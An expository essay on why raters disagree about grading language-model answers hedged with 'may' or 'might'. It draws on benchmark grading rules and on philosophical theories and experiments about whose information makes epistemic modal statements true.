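# What human raters disagree about when judging "might" and "may" in model outputs

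## What can a rater be judging when a model says "might"?

Language models often weaken their claims with expressions such as "might", "may", "probably" or "I think", which linguists call hedges. "Might" and "may" also belong to a narrower class, the epistemic modals, which speakers use to say what some body of information leaves open or settles. Developers hire raters to judge models' answers, partly to measure accuracy and partly to produce training data. Hedged answers are hard to judge because, if a model says that something might be so and it turns out not to be, it is not obvious whether the model has made a mistake.

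Suppose a user asks when to visit a museum, and the model answers, "It may be closed on Mondays." According to the rater's reference answer, which the organisers of the rating take to be correct, the museum is open on Mondays. One careful rater marks the model's answer wrong because a user who relied on it would have stayed away on Mondays for no reason. Another marks it right because it claims only that the museum might be closed, and many museums do close on Mondays. A third agrees that the answer is true but gives it a low mark because the user still doesn't know when to go.

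The raters disagree about what they are supposed to be judging, even though they all read the sentence correctly and have the opening hours right. They could be judging at least five things.

| Object of judgement | Question for the rater | If the museum is open | If the museum is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded content | Is it closed on Mondays? | Wrong | Right |
| Possibility claim | Does the relevant information leave closure open? | Right on the model's information, wrong on the rater's | Right on either |
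| Warrant | Did the model's evidence justify the answer? | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |
| Likelihood conveyed | Does closure sound as likely as it should? | Too likely, if "may" sounds strong | Too unlikely, if "may" sounds weak |
| Usefulness | Does the answer help the user pick a day? | Hardly, and it may mislead | Somewhat |

Some graders judge only the embedded content of a model's answer (linguists also call it the prejacent), which is what remains without the hedge. In the museum example, this is the claim that the museum is closed on Mondays. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model compares each answer with a reference, and an answer that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". A similar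 example in the grader's instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The reply says it may be the case that Obama's child is named James and recommends checking, and it is graded "incorrect". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) adopted the same rule for its own grader.

One view described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* supports this way of grading. On that view, "may" and "might" only express the speaker's lack of confidence and don't change the content of the sentence. If that view is right, the model's output was a weak assertion that the museum is closed, and a rater who grades that claim is grading the content of the model's output.

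On the standard view, "may" changes the content. The whole sentence means that some body of information does not rule out the embedded content. Khoo and Phillips give the usual truth condition in *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*. "Might p" is true relative to a body of information if p holds in at least one of the ways the world could be that are compatible with that information. So "Terry may not do well on the test", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can be true even if Terry does well, and the model's sentence is not false just because the museum is open.

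The claim that something may be closed is false if the relevant information rules out closure, but the sentence doesn't specify whose information is relevant. Here, the rater's information rules out closure, but the model's did not. Contextualists hold that whose information counts depends on the situation in which the statement is made, while relativists hold that it depends on who is assessing the statement. The label "wrong" doesn't show whether the rater ignored "may" and checked only the claim that the thing is closed, or took "may" seriously and judged the possibility claim against the reference answer.

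Whether "might" or "may" is warranted depends on the evidence the speaker had at the time. If the model had the museum's web page, which listed Monday hours, then "It may be closed on Mondays" was careless. If it had only the museum's name and the general knowledge that museums often close on Mondays, the answer was reasonable, even if the rater later finds out that the museum is open. A rater who sees only the question, the answer and the reference cannot tell which evidence the model had. Searching for more information doesn't solve this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters could search online before labelling each sentence of a model's answer "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Disputed" or "Unsupported". A label based on such a search reflects the evidence the rater found, which may not be the evidence the model had.

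A hedge also gives the reader an impression of how likely a claim is to be true, and a rater can judge that impression without knowing anything about museums. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) had a language model do this by scoring each assertion in an answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it seemed to be true, based only on the answer's wording and with special attention to hedges. How likely "may" sounds to people has to be measured, and it varies from person to person.

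A truthful answer can be nearly useless. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions, had human evaluators judge truth and informativeness separately. Replying "I have no comment" to an answerable question earned 1.0 for truth and 0.1 for informativeness. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) use "I am not sure" as an example of an answer that is truthful but not informative, which amounts to the "right but useless" verdict. The museum answer is somewhat more informative, since it gives the user a reason to check before setting out, and *TruthfulQA* gave qualified answers 0.7 for informativeness.

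Raters seem to agree more when they judge these objects separately. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two of its authors scored whether the content of each model's reply was correct and recorded the strength of its wording in a separate column, with "might" and "I think" at the weakest of three levels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.853 for correctness. For wording it was only 0.498 at first, and it rose to 1.0 after both raters reread the definitions and scored the column again. Two raters who also wrote the study are a small and unusual sample, but the increase suggests that they had been applying different definitions rather than noticing different things in the text.

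Written definitions also differ on whether a hedged answer commits the model to a claim. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the SimpleQA grader mark each answer ten times, then read the answers whose marks varied most. Soft refusals and hedges were among the recurring patterns, and the grader was inconsistent about whether they were attempts at all. The revised instructions, like the originals, count a hedged commitment to one wrong answer as incorrect. But a reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's children and settles on none, which the original instructions listed as incorrect, now counts as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) goes further with its own three-way grader, which applies "not attempted" to uncertain answers as well as refusals, so "It may be closed on Mondays" could well get that label. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) has a rubric for a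 different purpose, spotting answers that contradict themselves, and it treats "possibly" and "probably" as marking differences in confidence rather than definite conclusions.

### When the museum is closed

Now suppose that, according to the reference answer, the museum is closed on Mondays. The embedded content is then true. The possibility claim is also true, no matter whose information counts, because nobody can know something that rules out a truth. The response seems certain to get full credit, and on SimpleQA it would. Wei and colleagues list as correct a reply in which the model says that most people would say Malia and Sasha, but that it is not sure and would have to double check.

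*TruthfulQA* gave a "qualified truth" 0.8 where a plain truth got 1.0, and a "qualified lie" 0.2 where a plain falsehood got 0. It then converted every score to true or false at a threshold of 0.5, so a hedge could never change the final verdict.

The case for taking something off a rating rests on the expectation that speakers say as much as they know. *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* sets out the reasoning. A cooperative speaker makes the strongest statement their knowledge allows. If they choose a weaker word over a stronger one, the listener infers that they weren't in a position to use the stronger one, and often that the stronger statement is false. For example, "Some of the students passed" suggests that not all of them did, although it would be literally true if they all had. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. "May" works similarly. In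 *The Acquisition of Epistemic Modality*, Ozturk and Papafragou (2015) give the example "The toy may be under the sofa", which literally means only that the toy could be there, but implies that this isn't certain.

Adults do not agree on whether a speaker who breaks this expectation has said something false. *Some Pieces Are Missing* recounts an experiment in which Noveck asked people to judge sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks". All giraffes have long necks, so the sentence is true but weaker than it should be. Among children aged eight to ten, 89% accepted such sentences as true, compared with 41% of adults. Researchers have also found children accepting "might" where the facts called for "must". The split among adults is more relevant here because they all knew the facts and still disagreed about whether the sentences were true.

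By analogy, a rater who knows that the museum is closed may feel that "may" understates the fact. Whether it does depends again on the model's evidence. If the model had been given the opening hours, it implied an uncertainty that it had no reason for. If it hadn't, "may" was as much as it could honestly say, and a rater who deducts credit is penalising it for not knowing, which is fair on a test of knowledge but odd on a test of honesty. The response format can also matter. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* (2019) found that the number of options offered to participants changes how often they appear to draw the inference. If that carries over to raters, the same person could pass "may" on a yes/no item and mark it down on a five-point scale.

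### Which "may"?

So far "may" has been about information, but it has other uses. "You may enter" gives permission, and learning who actually enters cannot refute it. "This drug may cause drowsiness" describes what the drug can do. A pharmacist who knows everything about the drug can say this without implying that they lack information, and a patient who takes the drug and stays awake has not shown it to be false.

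The museum answer can be read in this last way. "It may be closed on Mondays" can mean that the museum is closed on some Mondays, such as those in winter or on public holidays. A rater who reads it that way will look for exceptions in the reference answer and mark the model right if there are any, without having to decide whose information counts.

The distinction also affects what we can conclude from existing labels. *TruthfulQA* marks the answer "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" as false. An evaluator who took "may" fully into account would still mark it false, because the natural reading is that knuckle-cracking can lead to arthritis, and the reference answer, that nothing in particular happens, contradicts that. The label therefore doesn't show that evaluators ignore "may" and judge only the claim it hedges.

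People often disagree about which sense a modal verb has. *Quirk or Palmer* (Owan, Gini and Kang, 2022) collected three crowd workers' labels for the modal verb in each of 4,540 conversational utterances, under two classification schemes from linguistics. Agreement was 0.58 with eight categories and 0.60 with three. Workers often labelled sentences like "I may go to the store today" as both ability and possibility, perhaps because they were recording what followed from the sentence rather than what "may" meant in it. Of the 161 utterances where "may" had a majority label under the three-way scheme, 99 were labelled epistemic, 25 permission or obligation, and 37 ability, will or circumstance. Workers were less likely to read "might" as permission. Under the eight-way scheme, the majority chose permission for 19 of 153 uses of "may" and one of 347 uses of "might".

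More context would not necessarily settle which sense is meant. Owan and colleagues found no correlation between the length of an utterance and disagreement about it. Van Dooren, Dieuleveut and colleagues observe in *Learning what must and can must and can mean* that a situation often fits several senses at once, so even adults cannot always tell which one the speaker intends. The same problem arises in specialised text. In *MIST* (2022), which labels the functions of modal verbs in scientific writing, some annotators overused or underused the label "uncertainty". None of these annotators was rating a model's answers. Raters of model outputs probably disagree about the senses of "may" in the same way, but this is an inference.

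### From verdict to label

Raters' judgements reach a model in a few standard forms. One is the paired comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and records which is better. This record, called a preference label, doesn't include what the rater meant by "better". Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of these labels until it can score new answers by itself, and then use its scores to train the language model.

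Human raters in *RAG-QA Arena* (2024) followed instructions that put truth first. If only one answer was wholly truthful, they were to prefer it; if both were, they were to prefer the one with more truthful or helpful information. Raters can follow these instructions and still reach different verdicts. Suppose a museum is free on Sundays and open on Mondays, and a rater compares "Entry is free on Sundays" with "Entry is free on Sundays, and it may be closed on Mondays". A rater who judges the embedded content, that the museum is closed on Mondays, finds an untruth in the longer answer and prefers the shorter. A rater who judges the possibility claim by what the model knew finds both answers truthful and prefers the longer because it contains more information. A rater who thinks the remark about Mondays is useless might call it a tie.

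With a scale, raters give a number instead. The 0-to-4 truthfulness scale in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), written for a language model acting as judge, covers false claims, misleading framing, omissions and overgeneralisations in a single score, so a middling mark for the museum answer could reflect any of these. A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one, though in practice graders also apply rubrics as a whole. RAND compared five ways of using language models to grade with rubrics, including a single rubric, a list of items and a breakdown into separate criteria. Raters have little to disagree about with an item such as "states that the museum is open on Mondays", because the hedged answer plainly fails it, but "contains no false statement" leaves them with every question in the table.

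Hedges are only one source of disagreement among raters, and perhaps not a large one. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversational turn independently, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. So if raters disagree about a hedged answer, that alone doesn't show that the hedge caused the disagreement.

Hedges are worth separate study because philosophers and linguists have spent two decades on a situation with the same structure as the rater's. In an example from Khoo and Phillips, Jones does not know whether some keys are in a drawer, while Smith has looked and seen that they are not. Jones says that they might be in the drawer. In the cases that have driven the debate, someone in Smith's position overhears a remark like this from outside the conversation, for instance over a wiretap, and has to decide whether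 it was true. Such a person is called a better-informed assessor here, meaning someone who judges a hedged statement while knowing more than its speaker did. A rater with a reference answer seems to be in the same position, and so does a rater who has just looked up the opening hours.

The parallel between eavesdroppers and raters is an inference. The philosophical cases are invented conversations between people, and an eavesdropper has no grading guidelines, no form for marking answers incorrect, and no job that depends on completing one. It is also fairly clear what Jones knows about the keys, but much less clear what counts as a model's information about a museum. It could be the text of the conversation, the pages the model retrieved, or everything in its training data, some of which it may be unable to recall when asked. A rater who wants to judge "It may be closed on Mondays" by what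 the model knew must first decide which of these counts, usually with only the answer as evidence.

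## Whose information makes a "might" statement true?

A rater who works out what the model knew about the museum may still have the wrong information in hand, because the truth of "It may be closed on Mondays" might depend on what somebody else knew. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whose information matters. Most of them nevertheless start from the usual truth condition, on which "might p" is true if p holds in at least one possibility that the relevant information leaves open. Von Fintel and Gillies (2008), in *CIA Leaks*, set this out formally. If S is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that the information does not rule out, then:

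- "Might p" is true relative to S if and only if ∃w ∈ S such that p is true at w.
- "Must p" is true relative to S if and only if ∀w ∈ S, p is true at w. In words, p holds in every world in S.

Epistemic "may" works like "might". As information accumulates, S shrinks, so fewer "might" statements are true and more "must" statements are. In the museum example, the model's S includes worlds where the museum is closed on Mondays and the rater's S does not, and the truth condition doesn't specify which S the rater should use.

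### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that the speaker's situation fixes S, much as it fixes whom "I" refers to. On this view, a "might" statement is true for every judge or false for every judge. In the simplest version, S contains the worlds that the speaker's own knowledge leaves open. Von Fintel and Gillies discuss an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, in which two people watch a man approach. The one further away sees only an outline and says it might be Fred. The one nearby sees that it is Martin and says it cannot be Fred. Kratzer counted both statements as true because each concerned the speaker's own evidence.

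This speaker-only version explains why people readily say "might" when they don't know. As MacFarlane (2006) points out in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, it also explains why "Joe might be in Boston, but I know he isn't" sounds contradictory. But it gives a better-informed hearer no reason to deny the statement. The two people watching the man seem to disagree, but they wouldn't be disagreeing if each were describing their own evidence.

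In MacFarlane's example, you overhear Sally in a coffee queue, and you know that Joe is in Berkeley because you saw him there an hour ago. If Sally says "Joe might be in Boston", MacFarlane expects you to judge that she has said something false, although she would have said nothing false with "For all I know, Joe's in Boston". Yet on the speaker-only version, the two sentences make the same claim. Sally would also naturally say "I was wrong" once someone corrected her, even though she was right about what she knew.

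The usual repair is to count other people's information as well. *Epistemic Modals in Context* (Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson 2005) quotes the philosopher Keith DeRose's version, on which a statement that p is possible is true if nobody in the relevant community knows that p is false and its members have no relevant way to find out. Some uses of "might" clearly depend on a group's information. *A Flexible Contextualist Account of Epistemic Modals* (Dowell 2011) retells a case of DeRose's in which John has had a test that can rule out cancer, and the doctors have the results. Jane says that she doesn't know whether John might have cancer and that only the doctors know. If only Jane's information counted, this would make no sense, because she knows that she can't rule cancer out.

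Contextualists usually pool the knowledge of a group G, so that a world stays in S only if it fits what every member knows (S = ⋂ Sₓ for x in G, where Sₓ is member x's set). Pooling can exclude a possibility that no member could exclude alone. MacFarlane borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Teller in which one detective knows that a murdered man's nephew was ten miles away all evening, and another knows the murder took place between seven and eight. Each thinks the nephew might have done it until they compare notes and see that he couldn't have.

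If the relevant group includes the hearer, the hearer's denial of "Joe might be in Boston" makes sense, but Sally was not entitled to say it, because she had no idea what the other people in the queue knew about Joe. People outside the queue could also reject her statement, as naturally as a friend standing beside her. MacFarlane imagines a woman called Jane stepping out of a closet with news of Joe's whereabouts, and someone listening to a recording of the conversation a year later. To respect all their verdicts, Sally's statement would have to mean that nobody who will ever consider it knows otherwise. She has no grounds for claiming that, even though her remark is an ordinary use of "might".

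The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the relevant information also includes what people could find out by a practicable investigation. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would show that the lost ship sank at least thirty miles further south, so Hacking judged the mate's statement false. MacFarlane replies that the mate could sensibly say that the wreck may be here, that it may be further south, and that the crew should check the log before diving. If Hacking were right, the mate would be admitting that half of what he had just asserted might be false, but the speech doesn't sound like such an admission.

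Dowell defends contextualism by letting the speaker choose the group whose information counts, as long as a reasonable hearer could infer the choice from the situation. The group need not include the speaker. For example, if Ann jumps into a bush to avoid being seen by Bill, and Bill, watching from a window, explains her jump by saying "I might be on that bus", only Ann's information matters.

One objection to group readings is that they leave speakers not entitled to say what they say. Dowell replies that sometimes speakers aren't entitled to say it. When they have no idea what their hearers have already ruled out, they do better to ask "Could it be there?" than to say "It might be there". Dowell reports that most of the roughly 150 people who read or heard drafts of the paper agreed. Their agreement is weak evidence about ordinary speakers, because most of them were philosophers and Dowell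 had just reminded them of the difference between speaking correct English and having grounds for what one says. Dowell also expects judgements to split when hearers can't tell which group the speaker meant. That would fit the museum raters, who have little information about which group was meant.

### Relativism

Relativists drop the assumption that the speaker's situation settles S. Their best-known case comes from *Epistemic modals, relativism and assertion* (Egan 2007). James Bond has planted a microphone in the villains' headquarters, left false evidence that he is in Zurich, and gone home to London. There he and the CIA officer Felix Leiter hear one villain tell his chief, Blofeld, "Bond might be in Zurich." Blofeld can properly reply "That's true," but Leiter, who is sitting beside Bond, cannot. Egan thinks Leiter should call the statement false.

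Egan's argument runs as follows. It is appropriate for Blofeld to call the statement true and for Leiter to call it false. Appropriate verdicts of this kind are accurate unless something has gone wrong, and nothing has gone wrong here. So one and the same utterance is true relative to Blofeld and false relative to Leiter. In MacFarlane's formal treatment, "might" keeps its usual truth condition and only the source of S changes:

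- **Contextualism.** "Might p", said in situation c, is true if and only if ∃w ∈ S_c such that p is true at w. S_c contains the worlds left open by what the speaker, or the speaker's group, knows in c.
- **Relativism.** "Might p", said in situation c and assessed from situation a, is true if and only if ∃w ∈ S_a such that p is true at w. S_a contains the worlds left open by what the assessor knows in a.

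The relativist holds that a "might" statement is true for a given judge when that judge's information does not rule out the embedded content. Egan's version is slightly broader and counts everything within the judge's "epistemic reach", including what a cooperative companion would readily tell them.

MacFarlane (2010), in *Epistemic Modals*, uses relativism to give rules for conversation. Speakers may say "might p" if it is true on the information they have, hearers may reject it if it is false on theirs, and speakers should retract it once it is false on their updated information. Sally was entitled to speak, you were entitled to disagree, and she should take the statement back when you tell her about Joe. Taking it back doesn't mean admitting she was careless, just as Sherlock Holmes was justified in naming the butler if all the evidence pointed to him, even if the butler turns out to be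 innocent.

Relativism also makes sense of how people report one another's beliefs. In a story from Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson, a reporter says that Professor Granger might be in Prague while Granger is lying on a beach in the South Pacific. She can correctly report that he thinks she might be in Prague. If "might" always depended on the speaker's information, she would be saying that he has a belief about what she knows.

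Egan admits that not everyone wants Leiter to say "That's false", and suggests that people hesitate because it sounds like accusing Number 2 of a mistake. People are much surer that Leiter should refuse to agree. A rater who marks the museum answer wrong could be calling it false or only refusing to agree with it.

### Objections to relativism

Von Fintel and Gillies doubt that rejecting a "might" statement shows that it is false. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, Pascal is trying to guess Mordecai's hidden row of colours and says that there might be two reds. Mordecai, who knows the answer, can say "That's wrong. There aren't", which denies that there are two reds, rather than that there might be. He can also say "That's right. There might be", even if he knows that there aren't. A hearer can also object to the speaker's grounds. In von Fintel and Gillies's retelling of the Bond case,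 Blofeld makes the statement, and he could be wrong to have trusted planted evidence even though what he said was true.

MacFarlane answers by comparing Sally's statement with a report of a rumour. If someone tells you that you are rumoured to be leaving California, you can reply "That's false", meaning that you are staying. Your informant has no reason to say "Then I was wrong", because the rumour did exist. Sally does have a reason to say it, which suggests that she is taking back the whole "might" statement. Nor can she be admitting that her grounds were bad, because they were fine. This seems a good answer for cases in which speakers withdraw their "might" statements, but they don't always do so. In von Fintel and Gillies's dialogue about lost keys, a speaker insists that she only said the keys might be in a drawer.

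Statements that mention several possibilities are a harder problem for relativists. Suppose a grandmother says, "It might be a boy, and it might be a girl." Relative to the information of anyone who has seen the scan, one half of this is false, so the whole statement should be false too. MacFarlane accepts this and adds only that telling her so would not be the proper response. Similarly, if a model answered, "It may be open on Mondays, and it may be closed," the answer would have to be false relative to any rater who knows the opening hours, even though its fault seems to be that it is uninformative.

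Another problem for relativism is that it seems to predict that old "might" statements become easier to call false as knowledge accumulates. Von Fintel and Gillies imagine a detective reading transcripts from the 1920s in which Al Capone says that some loot might be in a safe. The detective knows that someone opened the safe in the 1980s and found it empty, but it would be silly to announce that Capone was wrong. MacFarlane thinks it would be silly only because it would be pointless, since announcing that Capone was right would sound even odder. If the detective were still hunting for the loot, "Capone was wrong" would be natural. Flexible relativists go further and say that the standpoint a judge should take depends on the question at hand.

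The last objection concerns judges who know less than the speaker, as raters without a reference answer often do. Suppose a boss knows that exactly one of P, Q and R is a traitor. One informant writes that it must be P or Q, another writes that it must be Q or R, and the boss concludes that it is Q. Before the boss reads these notes, the boss's information leaves all three open, so both reports are false on the relativist truth condition, and it is strange to learn something from reports one takes to be false. MacFarlane replies that the boss can reason about what the informants must know to write such notes. The first must know that it isn't R, and the second that it isn't P. This reply works, but it makes trusting a report more roundabout than it seems.

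### Several claims at once

Von Fintel and Gillies propose that a bare "might" statement doesn't settle whose information counts. The speaker puts several claims in play at once, one for each group whose information could count in the situation. They call this range of possibilities a "cloud" of contexts, and their later chapter *'Might' Made Right* (2011) develops the idea. For the museum answer, the cloud could yield three claims, that closure is possible given the model's information, given the rater's, and given both combined.

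Speakers need grounds for only one of the claims, but hearers may judge the statement by the strongest claim on which they have an opinion, because they want as much information as they can get. The model was therefore entitled to say that the museum may be closed, and the rater is entitled to deny it. Once corrected, a speaker can retreat to the weakest claim or give up the statement. Speakers often give it up because nobody cares any longer who was right about the earlier evidence. Someone who says "As far as I know at the moment" has made only the weakest claim from the start and feels no pressure to retract it.

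This account fits the divided verdicts well, perhaps because it allows so much. MacFarlane points out that its rules let speakers deny what they have just said. Mordecai can tell Pascal "There might be two reds", since Pascal's information leaves that open. But as a hearer of his own words, he can also deny it, because the players' combined information rules it out. The rule for hearers also fails for "must". A "must" claim is stronger when the group is smaller, so hearers could reject one merely because they were ignorant. Dowell explains the split verdicts more simply, saying that the speaker makes one claim and hearers can't always tell which.

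### Objectivism and expressivism

The philosopher John Cantwell defends objectivism, the view that the truth of a "might" statement doesn't depend on anyone's information. If the embedded content is false, so is the statement, though the speaker may have been justified in making it. Group contextualism comes close to this view if the group includes everyone who will ever consider the matter, because a "might" statement would then be false if any of them later discovered that its content was false.

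Egan and colleagues give a reason to resist objectivism. People say "Granger might be in Prague" to commit themselves to less than they would by saying "Granger is in Prague", and they couldn't do so if both sentences were true in exactly the same circumstances. An objectivist can reply that "might" lowers the evidence a speaker needs without changing what makes the statement true. That reply works for the museum answer but has trouble with the grandmother. If objectivism is right, she can work out in advance that half of what she says is false, because the baby will not be both a boy and a girl, and it is hard to see how she could be justified in asserting it.

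Expressivists question whether "might" statements describe anything. On their view, "might p" expresses the speaker's openness to p, roughly as "ouch" expresses pain, whereas "For all I know, p" reports a state of mind. Grading only the embedded content, p, rests on a similar view.

One piece of evidence for expressivism is that "Suppose that it is raining and it might not be raining" sounds defective, an observation the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Seth Yalcin. If "it might not be raining" described what someone knows, the instruction would be easy to follow, since anyone can suppose that it is raining and that they don't know it.

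MacFarlane's 2006 paper raises two difficulties for the view that "might" only signals the speaker's openness to a possibility. In "If it might be raining, we should bring umbrellas", the speaker isn't expressing openness to rain, so "might" must have some other function there. Expressivists must also explain why Sally says "I was wrong", since she wasn't wrong to be open to Joe's being in Boston. *Seeing Through the Clouds* nevertheless recommends a form of expressivism over clouds of claims when speakers haven't settled exactly what they mean.

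### The museum under each theory

In the table's scenario, the museum is open on Mondays, the model's information did not rule out that it was closed, and the rater has the reference answer. The last column covers what the model should do if the user then tells it the opening hours.

| View | Is it true for the model? | Is it true for the rater? | Should the model withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
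| Speaker-only contextualism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group contextualism, rater included | No, though the model couldn't tell | No | Yes |
| Relativism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Several claims at once | Yes, on the weakest claim | No, on the strongest claim | It may, but need not |
| Objectivism | No, though it may have been justified | No | Yes |
| Expressivism | It suits the model's uncertainty but describes nothing | The rater doesn't share the uncertainty and can reject it | It should stop saying it, but has no false description to take back |

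Only speaker-only contextualism requires the rater to call the answer true. A rater who marks it wrong could be following any of the other views, and only experiments can show which of them fits people's verdicts. Some of the views also differ in the last column. Speaker-only contextualists would accept "I only said that it may be closed" as a reply to the user's correction, while relativists would want the model to take the statement back.

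### What is the model's information?

Applying these theories to language models is an inference, and it is hardest for contextualists, who need to know what information the speaker had. Suppose the model's training data included the museum's web page, with its Monday hours, but the model cannot reproduce those hours no matter how it is asked. Before answering, it retrieved two travel guides, neither of which had any information about Mondays. It also had a search tool that would have found the museum's page in seconds, but didn't use it. The verdict of speaker-only contextualism then depends on what counts as the model's information.

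| What counts as the model's information | Does it rule out Monday closure? | Is "It may be closed on Mondays" true? |
|---|---|---|
| The two retrieved guides | No | Yes |
| What the model can reproduce when asked | No | Yes |
| Everything in its training data | Yes | No |
| What it could have looked up | Yes | No |

Dowell discusses a case from von Fintel and Gillies that resembles a model answering from retrieved documents. The detective Schmolmes concludes that the gardener might be the culprit, although his interview notes rule the gardener out. His statement can seem false, and Dowell explains that Schmolmes meant to draw on his notes, so their contents count whether or not he took them in. By the same reasoning, if one of the guides had listed Monday hours in a paragraph that the model failed to use, the museum answer would be false. Dowell adds that not everyone finds Schmolmes's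 statement false, so raters who saw the guides could still disagree.

Raters could also disagree about what it takes to rule something out. Suppose a guide says the museum is open every day except 25 December. It never mentions Mondays, but it follows that the museum is open on nearly all of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which Holmes knows that Adler stole his pipe but hasn't concluded that someone stole it. If information rules out only what it explicitly contradicts, the model's answer that the museum might be closed on Mondays can still be true. If information rules out everything inconsistent with it, the answer is false, unless "closed on Mondays" can describe a museum that closes on a Monday only when it falls on 25 December.

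Training data differ from the hard drive in the encyclopedia's example because they contradict themselves. A statement about what the data on the drive leave open can be true or false even though nobody knows all of the data. But training data contain pages from different years that give different opening hours for the same museum. No possible world fits all of those pages, so S is empty. By the standard truth condition, every "might" statement would then be false and every "must" statement true. A contextualist therefore needs something narrower, such as what the model has learned well enough to reproduce, and finding that out means measuring the model's own confidence.

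Whether to count information the model could have looked up depends on the situation. The encyclopedia describes a student in an exam who writes that the answer might be "Gettier". The textbook would settle the question, but it isn't relevant because the student can't consult it. A model tested without a search tool is in the same position, but one with a search tool is more like Hacking's mate, who had the log within reach, and DeRose's condition about relevant ways of finding out could make its "might" statement false.

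Dowell would settle this by asking whose information the speaker recognisably intended to count. It is unclear whether a model has such intentions, and a rater who sees only the sentence could hardly recognise them. The wording can specify the information instead. If the model had written "Neither guide mentions Monday hours, so it may be closed", the guides would be the relevant information, and a rater who had them could check the claim. A relativist rater can decide whether the original answer is true without knowing any of this, because its truth depends on the rater's own information. But MacFarlane's rule for speaking still depends on the speaker's information, so even a relativist has to ask what information the model had before judging whether it should have given the answer.

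## Do people call a "might" statement false when its content is false?

Relativists and objectivists expect a better-informed assessor to call a "might" statement false once its content turns out to be false, as do contextualists who count the assessor's information. Philosophers long relied on their own reactions to decide whether people do this, and their reactions differed. Knobe and Yalcin (2014) asked almost 500 people online for *Epistemic modals and context*.

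In the main story, a mobster called Fat Tony fakes his death and plants convincing evidence of his murder at the docks. From his safehouse, he watches experts on the news discuss whether he is dead. Experts A and B have both looked closely at the evidence. Expert A says, "Fat Tony is dead." Expert B, who is more cautious, says, "Fat Tony might be dead." Readers know that Tony is alive, so they are in much the same position as a rater with a reference answer.

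In the first experiment, each of 130 participants saw one statement calling either Expert A's or Expert B's remark true or false, and rated it from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"). If relativists are right, both remarks should get the same verdict, because Tony isn't dead. Participants did call Expert A's remark false, but they leaned towards calling Expert B's true, agreeing significantly more that it was true than that it was false.

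A second experiment, with 123 participants, was closer to Egan's case of Bond and the microphone. Fat Tony himself told his henchmen either that what Expert B had said was true or that it was false, and participants rated their agreement with him. The results moved somewhat towards the relativist prediction, perhaps because it sounds odd for a living man to endorse the claim that he might be dead. But participants still agreed more with "true" than with "false".

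These results fit speaker-only contextualism best and are hard to explain under objectivism. They are weaker evidence against relativism than they seem. Knobe and Yalcin claim only to have removed one of its main supports, and a flexible relativist can reply that participants were judging from Expert B's standpoint.

### Saying "no" without saying "false"

If people think Expert B spoke truly, it is puzzling that "No, he's alive" is such a natural reply. Khoo's *Modal disagreements* argues that the puzzle comes from a mistake about what "no" does. An atheist and an agnostic both disagree with a believer who says that God exists, but only the atheist thinks the claim is false. Khoo calls the atheist's disagreement Type 1 and the agnostic's Type 2, and suggests that someone who says "no" to a "might" statement may be expressing Type 2 disagreement.

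People reject plain statements in this way too. If A says "Jim ate some of the cookies", B can answer "No, he ate all of them", even though B must believe that Jim ate some. B is objecting to the suggestion that some were left. A rater who marks down "It may be closed on Mondays" when the museum is closed on Mondays could be making the same kind of objection.

Khoo tested the idea by giving 60 online participants two stories and randomly assigning each person one of two questions. In the first story, Beth says "Jim is at home right now" after a phone call that she thought came from his house, but Jim is down the hall in his office. In the second, an investigator named Smith says that Fat Tony might be dead. One group rated whether each statement was false, and the other rated whether they would reply with something like "No, Jim is actually working in his office right now" or "No, Fat Tony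 is alive. He faked his death."

For Beth's plain statement, mean agreement was 5.60 with replying "no" and 6.10 with calling it false, a nonsignificant difference. For Smith's "might" statement, it was 5.03 with replying "no" but only 2.42 with calling it false. So participants were willing to reject Smith's statement but not to call it false.

The gap is large, but the reply that participants rated combined "no" with the news that Tony was alive. Participants might have accepted the whole reply because they wanted Smith to know this. A reply such as "Yes, but he's actually alive" would have been a useful comparison.

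Khoo's explanation builds on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of conversation, in which the common ground is what the people talking take for granted. To assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, and "no" declines the proposal, just as it can refuse an order. Someone who says "might p" usually proposes that the conversation not take not-p for granted. Smith is in effect asking his colleagues not to assume that Tony is alive. A colleague who knows that Tony is alive wants everyone to assume that he is, so she says "no", and she can do so even if she thinks Smith's sentence was true. Khoo allows for exceptions, such as Pascal and Mordecai's game of Mastermind.

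By the same reasoning, the answer "It may be closed on Mondays" is a request that the user not count on the museum being open. A rater who knows that it is open has a good reason to refuse this request on the user's behalf, and might do so by marking the answer "wrong". That raters use rating forms this way is an inference from conversations, but it would explain how a rater could understand "may" and still mark the answer down.

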